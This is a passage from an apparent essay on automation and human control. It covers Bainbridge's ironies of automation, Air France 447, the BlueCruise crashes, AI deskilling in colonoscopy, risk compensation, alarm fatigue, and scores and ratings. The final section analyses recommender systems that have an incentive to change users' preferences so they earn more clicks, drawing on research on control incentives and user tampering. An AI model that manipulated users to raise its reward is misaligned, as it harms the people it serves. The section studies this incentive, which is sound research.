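This blackout was avoidable, because there was a feasible remedy, but that does not answer Perrow's doubt that engineers will find the next harmful combination in time. His thesis is hard to test, though, because he gives no accident rate, and any system that has run safely for decades may just not have failed yet. He also treats coupling as more fixed than it is. Engineers can loosen it with a wider voltage margin, a short delay before a cut-out acts, or a cap on how much capacity a program may remove, though these measures cost money or reduce efficiency.

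Perrow is more convincing about organisations. The knowledge needed to prevent the blackout existed, but it was spread across companies and agencies that were each responsible for their own part. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, in Sur in English, reports that the CNMC found the same pattern when it inspected the power stations meant to restart the grid. Each station had passed its scheduled test of starting without outside power, but nobody had tested the next step, in which the stations, the grid and consumers have to work together.

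## How supervisors lose the ability to take over

When AWS's programs emptied the address record for its database, engineers needed more than two and a half hours to restore it by hand. The operators in the Spanish control room had little more than a minute to connect more reactors. The designers of both systems relied on people to step in when the automatic controls failed.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at taking over when a device fails. She wrote mainly about operators in the process industries, such as chemical plants. A designer who thinks that people are slow and unreliable will automate every task that can be specified. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the device and take over when it fails. These tasks are rare and difficult,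 and the operator no longer does the everyday work that would prepare her for them.

### From less practice to a late takeover

Supervisors lose *practice* first. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Skills fade without use, especially the judgement of gain and timing, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Like the autopilot with too high a gain and a late reading, she then corrects too much and too late. She can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from her own last correction.

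*Knowledge of the current state* takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a failing controller can read the panel but lacks the predictions and plans that a person already in control would have. A supervisor's general understanding of the plant also weakens, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

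Bainbridge concluded from experiments going back to 1950 that nobody, however hard they try, can maintain *vigilance* for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, and the operator is unlikely to notice if one stops working. Making her write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

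A good controller can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If the insulation slowly falls off a wall, a thermostat adds more heat, and someone watching only the room temperature sees almost no change until the heater reaches its maximum. The temperature then drops quickly, with no heating left in reserve. Bainbridge thinks automatic systems should therefore fail obviously, and should report unusual trends while they can still compensate for them.

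The operator thus notices the failure late, knows little about what led up to it, and is out of practice when she has to control a plant that is already behaving strangely. The more reliable the device, the less practice she gets, so operators of the most successful automation may need the most training. Bainbridge argues from scattered studies and does not estimate how often takeovers fail. Some steps in her argument are much better established than others.

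### Automation bias and mode confusion

People may also fail to take over because they trust the device. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a device's output over other evidence. A radiologist may ignore a shadow because the software did not mark it, or order a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it. This can happen to someone whose skills are intact and who would have judged the same image correctly without the software.

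*Mode confusion* arises when a person is wrong about which mode a device is in, and so about how it will respond. In January 1992 an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The French investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in another mode, in which the same dial set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as fast. On this account, the pilots gave a sensible command and the autopilot carried it out correctly, but the pilots' process model had the autopilot in the wrong mode.

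### A time budget for taking over

Having the right to override a device is different from being able to do so in time. The 737 MAX pilots could have cut the power to the stabilizer at any moment, but nobody had told them about the software that was moving it. A takeover succeeds only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm.

The time needed to act includes the time the action takes to have an effect. Suppose a car travelling at just under 75 mph (33.4 metres per second) is approaching a stationary car in its lane. The reaction times below are assumptions for an alert driver, and the car brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared.

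| Step | Time (seconds) | Distance covered (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the car | 0.3 | 10 |
| Understand that it is not moving | 0.6 | 20 |
| Decide to brake | 0.3 | 10 |
| Move a foot to the pedal | 0.3 | 10 |
| Brake to a stop | 4.8 | 80 |
| Total | 6.3 | 130 |

At its original speed the car would cover those 130 metres in 3.9 seconds. A driver who looks up with less time than that left cannot stop in time, though swerving may still work. A driver who has stopped paying attention will take longer over the first three steps, although automation does not change the braking distance. If a controller hides a developing fault, part of the time to harm passes before anyone knows there is a problem.

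Bainbridge accepts manual shutdown where the plant can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. She thinks failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot build one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people aboard. The captain had left the cockpit to rest. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes. The speed readings no longer matched, so the autopilot disconnected and the two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand.

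The readings were wrong for about a minute at most, and the aircraft was otherwise sound. The pilots needed only to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust until the readings were correct again. Instead, the pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it.

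The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone aboard. The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds in total, far longer than a driver gets, but the BEA found that the aircraft had left its safe range of flight within the first minute. To recover after that, the crew had to recognise the stall, a state none of them had ever experienced in an airliner, and push the nose down firmly.

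The automation made the diagnosis harder in two ways. Without reliable speed readings, the flight computers had switched to a mode that lacked the usual protection against stalling, so pulling back on the stick could stall the aircraft. One co-pilot read out the message about the change, but the other kept the nose up. Later the measured speed dropped so low that the computers treated the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning returned.

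This fits Bainbridge's argument closely. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable speed readings there. Automation left the crew a short, unfamiliar task, but it did not make the crash inevitable. The BEA also reviewed about a dozen earlier cases in which airliners lost their speed readings in cruise, and those crews had kept control.

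### Two crashes with hands-free driving

Drivers get less training than pilots and have less time to take over. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers the car and controls its speed on certain motorways. The driver may let go of the wheel but has to keep watching the road. On 24 February 2024 in San Antonio, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars at 72.4 mph, and both of their drivers died. Both crashes happened at night, and neither the Fords' drivers nor their automatic systems braked or steered before impact.

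Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. A separate emergency braking system can respond to stopped cars at higher speeds, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect this system to work in such conditions. Drivers therefore had to avoid a stopped car in a fast lane at night almost entirely on their own, but the owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit.

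A camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking, and the first alert comes after he has looked away from the road for five seconds. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car travels about 167 metres in that time. Under the time budget above, a driver who waited for the alert would have had to be about 300 metres from the stopped car when he looked away to have enough time to respond. Looking back at the road for at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer, so in principle a driver could avoid every alert by looking at the road for 0.2 seconds in every five, which is less than two and a half minutes in an hour.

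The San Antonio driver came close to this pattern. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the central screen, where the navigation would have been, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. His three glances ahead added up to at most 0.4 seconds. The monitoring system still classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. In both crashes a driver just ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicles, though the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. Someone watching the road could have seen the hazard but would have had little time to react.

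The NTSB names overreliance on the automation in the probable cause of both crashes, but its role is clearer in San Antonio. The Philadelphia driver might well have crashed an ordinary car. She was impaired by alcohol, and perhaps further by cannabis, had probably been using her phone, and was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Two crashes also cannot show whether BlueCruise makes driving more or less dangerous overall, and the data needed to find out are poor. Ford, for example, learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum.

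### Measured loss of skill

Colonoscopy allows a more direct comparison of people's skill before and after automation than accident reports do. The reports can show that someone took over badly, but rarely what that person could have done before the automation arrived. In a colonoscopy, doctors look through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

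Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. They compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

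| | Before AI | After, on days without AI | After, on days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the help become less focused and motivated when it is absent. That would be a change in attention more than a loss of skill, which seems plausible after only three months for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

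The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination, but the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took. The fall was largest at the centres with the highest initial rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that those rates may have been high partly by chance.

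The last column of the table shows that even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. That difference could be due to chance, or the AI may have made up for only part of a real loss of skill. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also have lowered the detection rates both with and without the AI, which is another reason to be unsure that the doctors lost skill.

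van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study under the same title, object to reading it as simple decline. They distinguish automation bias from *skill reallocation*, in which doctors practise a task less because a tool reliably does it and turn their attention elsewhere. In their view this becomes unsafe only when nobody preserves the skills needed for the times when the tool is missing or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers call their work hypothesis-generating.

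*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a replication, did not find the effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Among less experienced doctors the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. It was 36.3 per cent afterwards, but almost no gain remained once the analysis adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations.

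For the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. However, the Norwegian trial used a different AI system and counted polyps of any type. Some of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase, so the trial provides weaker evidence about them.

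*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline. The study followed doctors at one centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. Together, the three studies do not establish that AI makes experienced endoscopists worse at working without it, but the Polish result is a reason to keep measuring.

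The evidence for pilots is somewhat stronger. The Polish researchers cite a 2016 simulator study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, in which airline pilots with less recent practice flew a manual approach less precisely. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. This supports Bainbridge's claim about practice, though it doesn't show that the less precise pilots would crash.

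### Aviation's safety record

Flying became much safer over the decades when airliners became highly automated. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a drop of about 39 times. Automation doesn't explain all of this improvement, because engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and training also got better. But such a steep fall would be hard to explain if the loss of manual skill outweighed the benefits of automation.

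Bainbridge's argument is compatible with this record, because automation can prevent many ordinary accidents and still make the remaining failures harder to handle. Suppose it prevents 90 crashes out of 100 but causes five new ones through bad takeovers. Travellers are far safer, yet automation caused a third of the 15 crashes that still happen. Removing it to preserve people's skills would bring back 90 crashes to avoid five, so it makes more sense to improve how people take over.

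The airline record does not apply easily to cars. Airline pilots work in pairs, return regularly to the simulator, and usually have minutes to respond when something fails at cruising altitude. A driver using BlueCruise may be alone, has no required training in its limits, and may have four seconds to respond.

### What can be done about takeovers

For *manual practice*, her most direct remedy, Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that is impractical, time on a simulator. Training quick, accurate reactions requires a realistic simulator, but no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general strategies. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work with the AI switched off and separate monitoring of performance with and without it. The Polish centres already did something similar, since almost half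 of the examinations after the AI arrived took place without it. If the decline there was real, alternating days were not enough to prevent it.

*Driver monitoring* addresses attention rather than skill. The NTSB wants Ford's system to add up short distractions over a longer period, and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Both changes would close gaps that the crashes exposed. But the camera would still measure only where the eyes point, and a driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else. Monitoring also requires people to keep watching a device that almost never fails, which Bainbridge considered impossible to do for long.

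*Limiting the device's authority* takes away some convenience, but it works even when drivers are not paying attention. The NTSB recommends federal guidelines that would set maximum speeds for such systems according to what they can handle, and wants Ford to require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on. At the time of the crashes, drivers could switch emergency braking off and could set the speed-limit feature to cruise at up to 20 mph above the posted limit. Under the assumptions used in the time budget, a car needs about 120 metres to stop from the speed the Ford was doing, but 59 metres from 45 mph, the limit in the Philadelphia work zone.

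*Clear handover* means the person always knows which tasks the device is doing and is warned early before it stops doing them. Bainbridge compares unclear handovers to a team in which nobody knows who is responsible for what. She also notes that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. A device that detects its own trouble could hold the plant steady for as long as possible while it shows what has changed. This would have suited the Air France crew better than a sudden disconnection. It would not have helped the driver in San Antonio, because his car never requested emergency braking, so nothing would have triggered a handover.

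## How people adjust to scores, alarms and safety devices

Someone who uses Ford's BlueCruise every day could learn roughly how short a glance at the road prevents an alert, without knowing how the attention timer works. Only the driver adapts, because BlueCruise applies the same rule to everyone and doesn't learn from individual drivers' behavior.

A device follows a fixed rule, and people discover the rule by trial and error and adjust what they do to suit it. This is the simplest way for a device to change behaviour that its designers never meant to change. It can happen even when the device does not sense people, as with Latour's slamming door. Because thousands of people face the same rule, many develop the same habits, and the result can look planned. These changes, which researchers call *behavioural adaptation*, may cancel part of a device's benefit, add to it or redirect it.

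### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) stop the wheels from locking, so a driver who brakes hard can still steer. Few cars had them in the early 1980s, though they had done well in tests. For *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned a sample of Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without ABS, so careful drivers could not choose the safer car. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

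The cabs with ABS had no fewer accidents than those without, and possibly slightly more. According to an OECD report cited in *Accident Models: Risk Homeostasis* (Wilde, 2011), drivers of the ABS cabs also drove more carelessly. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers offset the benefit of the brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

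Random assignment makes this study stronger evidence than a comparison of private cars, but the study does not show that drivers cancelled the whole benefit of ABS. An earlier analysis of crash records had predicted that fitting ABS to every car would cut severe crashes in Germany by 10 to 15 per cent. Reliably detecting a fall of that size takes roughly 900 crashes in each group, which is a lot for one sample of taxi drivers. The brakes did have some effect, because the two groups had different types of crashes.

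American crash records show a similar pattern. According to NHTSA, cars with ABS had more single-vehicle crashes, which almost completely offset their advantage in other crashes. In one 2004 estimate, cars with ABS had 18 per cent fewer crashes with other vehicles but 35 per cent more in which they ran off the road. These two effects would cancel out if crashes between vehicles were about twice as common as run-off-road crashes.

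The extra crashes could be due to faster driving or to the brakes themselves. With ABS, a driver who panics and swerves can steer off the road, whereas a car with locked wheels would slide straight on. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more accidents among older men and women in cars with ABS. It suggested that something about the system kept many drivers from benefiting, even when they understood how ABS worked.

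NHTSA also tested directly whether drivers with ABS drove faster. Researchers measured speeds at the roadside, on wet and dry roads, and used number plates to find out which cars had ABS. Cars with ABS were slightly faster on average at each site, but the differences were small and could have been due to chance.

### A thermostat for risk

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, thinks almost any safety device should produce a result like Munich's. In his theory of *risk homeostasis*, people have a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose by being careful. When driving feels safer than the target, they speed up or pay less attention, and when it feels more dangerous, they take more care. Wilde compares this to a thermostat, which brings a room back to its set temperature after the sun warms it. Similarly, after brakes improve, drivers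 adjust until the accident rate per hour on the road returns to the level they accept.

It helps to separate this claim from the weaker one that drivers adapt somewhat. Researchers can write the response as a number, f, where

crashes prevented = (1 + f) × crashes the device would prevent if nobody changed their behaviour.

Suppose a device would prevent 20 crashes in every 100. If drivers give back none of that benefit (f = 0), it prevents all 20. If they give back half (f = −0.5), it prevents 10. If they give back all of it (f = −1), it prevents none, and at f = −1.5 there are 10 extra crashes. Wilde's theory implies that f is −1 in the long run, unless the device also changes the level of risk people accept. Most later research has found that people give back less than half of the benefit.

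Wilde has good evidence that drivers respond to how dangerous a road feels. On two-lane highways in New South Wales, cars went 3.2 km/h faster for every extra 30 centimetres of lane width. In Finland, researchers put reflector posts along 548 kilometres of randomly selected road and compared it with 586 kilometres without them. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and the accident rate did not fall. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, motor insurance claims fell by 40 per cent, then returned to normal within six weeks. Wilde thinks drivers overestimated the danger at first, then realised they had.

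In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, O'Neill and Williams object that drivers have nothing comparable to a thermostat's thermometer. Both worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. They find it absurd that motorists would follow the national accident rate and collectively adjust their driving to it. Personal experience does not help either, because someone who crashes once every ten years cannot tell that new brakes have reduced this to once every twelve.

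In Wilde's model, drivers also respond to a faster signal, comparing their target level of risk with the risk they perceive from moment to moment. This is more plausible, since a driver can feel speed and grip. But Wilde notes that a biased thermometer keeps a house at the wrong temperature. Accidents will return to their old level only if drivers judge correctly how much safer the car has become, and the model relies on the accident rate to correct their misjudgments.

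O'Neill and Williams accept that drivers adapt to changes in brakes, headlights and handling, which they can feel, but don't expect them to adapt to airbags, which make no difference until a crash. The evidence on seat belts suggests that adaptation also depends on the driver. After Newfoundland made belts compulsory, their use rose from 16 to 77 per cent. Driving there changed no more than in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways. Wilde cites a study in which people who normally didn't wear belts drove faster and closer to the car in front once they had to wear them.

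Police records from Israel also point to a minority of drivers. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* uses a year of national data on three safety systems. Cars with these systems got more speeding tickets, but only among cars that also had parking tickets. This is weaker evidence than the evidence from Munich, because drivers who like to speed may choose better-equipped cars.

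Other figures suggest that people don't take enough extra risk to cancel the whole benefit of a safety device. The Insurance Institute found in 2010 that motorcycles with ABS were 37 per cent less likely to be in a fatal crash than models without it, though their buyers may have been more careful riders. *Positive Externalities from Active Car Safety Systems* (2013) reports that in German accidents, cars with ABS or electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, reduced the damage when another driver was at fault. Any extra recklessness had therefore not cancelled the benefit in those accidents, but this doesn't show whether there were fewer of them.

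O'Neill and Williams also point out that American road deaths per head fell by 26 per cent between 1966 and 1987, and by another 18 per cent after that. Wilde could answer that people's target level of risk had fallen, but unless someone measures that target separately, his answer would fit any accident rate and the theory would predict nothing.

### Alarms that staff learn to ignore

People can also stop responding to a warning. In *alarm fatigue*, staff learn to ignore a device because it often gives false alarms. This can happen even when the device is quite accurate.

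Suppose a hospital monitor checks patients for a dangerous event that is present in 1 per cent of checks. It catches 95 per cent of these events and sounds falsely in 5 per cent of the other checks. In 10,000 checks, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No event | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or about 16 per cent. A nurse who answers every alarm leaves other patients five times out of six for nothing, so it is understandable if she starts to wait and see. If she answers one alarm in six and cannot tell which are real, she responds to about 16 of the 100 events. The monitor still detects 95 of them. (The figures are invented, and how many alarms staff really ignore will depend on the ward.)

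A more sensitive monitor hardly helps. If it caught 99 per cent of events, 17 per cent of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise that share to 49 per cent. The monitor could also sound the alarm only after two positive checks in a row. If the errors are independent, 78 per cent of alarms are then real, but the monitor misses ten events instead of five and warns later about the rest. The errors may well not be independent, because a loose electrode can spoil both checks, just as a common cause can make redundant channels in an aircraft fail together.

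A manufacturer might instead make the alarm sound until somebody presses a button. This makes the staff part of a feedback loop, as the seat-belt chime does with the driver, but the monitor senses only the button. Nurses may learn to press it very quickly, whether or not they look at the patient.

### From safety bonuses to credit scores

In *Safety Incentive Programmes*, Wilde proposes countering risk compensation by rewarding people for not having accidents. A German plan promised professional drivers 350 marks for every half-year without an at-fault accident. Direct accident costs fell to less than a third of their previous level in the first year and, he reports, stayed there for over three decades. In California, drivers who knew that a year without accidents would earn them a free one-year licence extension had 22 per cent fewer accidents in the first year. In one version of the scheme,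 drivers were not told about the benefit until they received it, so they could not adjust their driving to earn it, and their records got worse.

Wilde admits that, as a side effect, people report fewer of their minor accidents. The bonus depends on the accident record, which a driver can protect either by avoiding accidents or by not reporting them.

Bonuses are designed to change behaviour, whereas banks adopted credit scores to decide whom to lend to. Cristianini and Scantamburlo argue that these scores have come to regulate consumers as well. In the score of FICO, an American analytics company, payment history counts for 35 per cent, the amount owed (including the share of available credit in use) for 30 per cent, and the length of the credit history for 15 per cent.

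The loop might work as follows for a borrower who owes $4,000 on cards with a $5,000 limit (the interest rates and her response are invented).

1. **Score.** She is using 80 per cent of her available credit, which lowers her score.
2. **Price of credit.** She wants $10,000 for a car, to repay over five years. The lender offers 12 per cent interest, but would charge 7 per cent with a better score. The difference comes to nearly $1,500.
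3. **Changed spending.** She cancels a holiday, waits a few months and pays the cards down to $1,500.
4. **New score.** She now uses 30 per cent of her credit, her score rises and the lender offers 7 per cent.

If she runs up her card balances again, her score falls and the next loan costs more. This happens even if nobody at the bank or the scoring company cares about her holiday. She could also have asked the card company to double her limit, which would have halved the share of her credit in use without her repaying anything.

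Someone who has no holiday to cancel may take the loan at 12 per cent and pay $222 a month instead of $198. The higher payment makes her more likely to miss one, which would lower her score again. This is positive feedback, where the response to an error makes the error larger. Cristianini and Scantamburlo warn that scoring whole societies could amplify small differences in this way, making the poor poorer and the rich richer.

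Each new use of a score increases the effect that a change in the score has on a person. Employers, landlords and utility companies may also check a credit report, so a few late bills can lose someone a job or a flat as well as raise their interest rate. A score can also depend on things the borrower does not control. According to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whom Cristianini and Scantamburlo quote, the German credit rating Schufa can fall because a person's neighbours have bad credit. The lower rating may harm that person, who can do nothing to correct it except move house.

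How borrowers adapt to a credit score depends on what it counts. Traditional scores reward people for borrowing less. Newer ones, from companies such as Alibaba's affiliate Sesame Credit, also use data on shopping and social contacts. Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite an argument that these newer scores give users a reason to buy and rent more through the platforms and to make friends with highly rated people.

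University rankings began as information for the public too. The sociologists Espeland and Sauder (2007) call measures like these *reactive*, because the people measured respond by changing what is measured. According to Cristianini and Scantamburlo's summary of their findings, universities changed how they selected students, spent money and organised work to rise in the rankings. Some hired "ranking managers" and manipulated internal rules. Espeland and Sauder attribute part of this to *commensuration*, turning different qualities into one number. The number draws attention to whatever the formula includes and away from the rest.

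Rankings also differ from credit scores in that one university can move up only if another moves down, whereas all borrowers could in principle pay their bills on time. A university that changes nothing may therefore lose places as its rivals adapt, which puts pressure even on universities that think the ranking is nonsense.

### Work managed by an app

A ride-hailing platform measures its workers far more often than a lender measures borrowers. As Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe it, Uber's app tracks how many rides drivers accept and cancel, how long they are logged in and, through their phones' sensors, how they drive. It motivates them with selected figures, such as being in the top 10 per cent, and shows them where demand is high. Passengers rate each trip. According to a 2018 account by Alex Rosenblat, Uber could "deactivate" drivers in some of its services if their average rating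 fell below 4.6 stars out of five.

In 2013 the publisher and investor Tim O'Reilly held up driver ratings as a model for regulating society, because they eliminate drivers who provide poor service. Removing the worst drivers can raise the average even if the others carry on as before. The ratings control a driver only if she changes her behaviour to stay above the cutoff.

Rosenblat reports that some drivers put up with bad behaviour from passengers because they fear a retaliatory review. If a driver's average covers the last 100 ratings (an assumed number), one angry passenger who gives one star instead of five lowers it by 0.04. A driver on 4.62 would fall to 4.58 and could lose access to work. It is hard to believe that Uber wanted its drivers to tolerate abuse, but they do so because of a rule it wrote to improve service.

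Drivers also look for gaps in the rules. For example, a driver might refuse short rides because they pay badly, which inconveniences passengers. Tracking the acceptance rate closes that gap but gives drivers another score to maintain. This evidence comes from what drivers and companies have said, and does not show how many drivers changed their behaviour or by how much.

### Which cases are control

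To pass the four-part test, a device has to sense a person's behaviour, change it to serve the device's own target and correct any lapse. It does not have to learn, so even a fixed rule can pass.

| Device | What it senses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | The wheels | Adjustment only |
| Ordinary patient alarm | The patient | Adjustment only |
| Alarm that sounds until someone presses a button | The button | Control of pressing the button |
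| BlueCruise attention timer | The driver's eyes | Control of brief glances at the road |
| Safety bonus | Reported accidents | Control of driving and of reporting |
| Credit score with risk-based prices | Payments and debts | Control of borrowers who can respond |
| App ratings | Passengers' opinions, rides accepted | Control of drivers who need the work |

The brakes would fail the test even if Wilde were entirely right, because in his theory the driver is the controller. She keeps risk at a level she chooses, and the brakes are a disturbance that she counteracts.

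A credit score passes the test only in combination with a lender. The score is only a sensor, and the price of credit is the actuator. Together they make careless borrowing expensive, which helps to keep loan losses down, as the lender wants. Cristianini and Scantamburlo also claim that the system's purpose is to regulate consumers, but that does not follow from the test.

It is harder to say whether university rankings are control devices. They measure what universities do, and a university that ignores the formula falls in the ranking and perhaps loses applicants. But it is unclear what quantity a ranking holds steady or raises, because the average rank never changes. If the quantity is how closely universities match the formula, rankings count as control devices. However, a publisher who would be just as happy with any other order of universities is not trying to make them match the formula.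 On this reading, the universities are competing with one another under a fixed rule.

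## Why learning systems gain by changing their users

A credit score's formula stays the same however borrowers respond, so only the borrowers adapt. A system that recommends videos or articles adapts too, because its training favours whatever has earned more clicks. If showing someone an item changes what she clicks next week, that change also affects how many clicks the system earns. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) write in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that standard designs don't account for this and treat viewers' preferences as fixed.

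### An app with two items

Suppose an app shows a user one item a day and scores a point for each click. She clicks item A with probability 0.5. She clicks item B with probability 0.4 at first, but each showing of B raises that probability by 0.1, up to 0.9. The table gives the expected number of clicks (the figures are invented).

| Days counted | Always A | Always B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
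| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | B |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.5 | B |

No mixture of A and B does better at any of these lengths. The program's *horizon* is the number of days it counts. Showing B gets a tenth of a click less than showing A on the first day, the same on the second and more from the third day on, so the program picks A with a horizon of one or two days and B with a horizon of four or more.

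The score counts only clicks and does not measure influence. For the same number of clicks, it is the same whether B is jazz or a conspiracy theory. The program also needs no information about the user's tastes. A training process that tries different plans and keeps the one with the highest ten-day total will select B without any information about why B did better.

### Control incentives

Researchers analyse such cases with a *causal influence diagram*, which shows what a system decides, what it is scored on, and what lies in between, with arrows from causes to effects. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, draw one for a program that selects social media posts. Two paths lead from its decision to its score:

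- posts shown → clicks
- posts shown → user's opinion → clicks

A program can get more clicks in two ways. The designers intended the first, in which the program finds posts that suit the user. In the second, the posts change the user, who then clicks more. For example, a user who becomes more emotional may be easier to predict.

A system has a *control incentive* over a variable X if it could score differently by changing X through its own decisions. Carey and colleagues define this precisely by comparing E[U], the expected score under an optimal policy, with E[U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub>], the expected score under the same policy if X behaved as though the system had made some other decision, d. The system has a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, the two scores differ in some situation for some d.

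In the app, the best ten-day plan is to show B every day, which earns 7.5 clicks. If the user still saw B every day but her interest in it stayed at the level it would have had if she had been shown A, the app would earn 4.0 clicks, or 0.4 a day. The extra 3.5 clicks come entirely from the change in her, so the app has a control incentive over her interest in B.

Carey and colleagues prove that, whatever numbers a model uses, a control incentive is possible only if a path runs from the decision through the variable to the score. With a one-day horizon, the app has no such path because the click comes before the user's interest changes. But a path does not guarantee an incentive. With a two-day horizon, the user's interest in B could affect the second day's clicks, but the best plan is to show A on both days, so her interest in B makes no difference.

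An earlier definition left out the first half of the path and required only that a system would benefit if a variable changed. By that standard, a chess program would have an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, which it cannot bring about. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) kept the newer idea but renamed it an *instrumental control incentive*.

### Having an incentive and acting on it

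A control incentive is a property of the best policies, which a real program may never find. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) says that a system has an instrumental goal to cause something only if it can cause it and would gain reward by doing so. Even then, training has to find the behavior that earns this reward.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three stages. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* if the training method could learn that it does, given enough data, and *pursued* if the program does it. In the two-item app over ten days, the incentive to show B is present. It is not revealed if training credits each showing only with that day's click. It may be revealed but not pursued if the data are too noisy for the program to detect that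 B improves.

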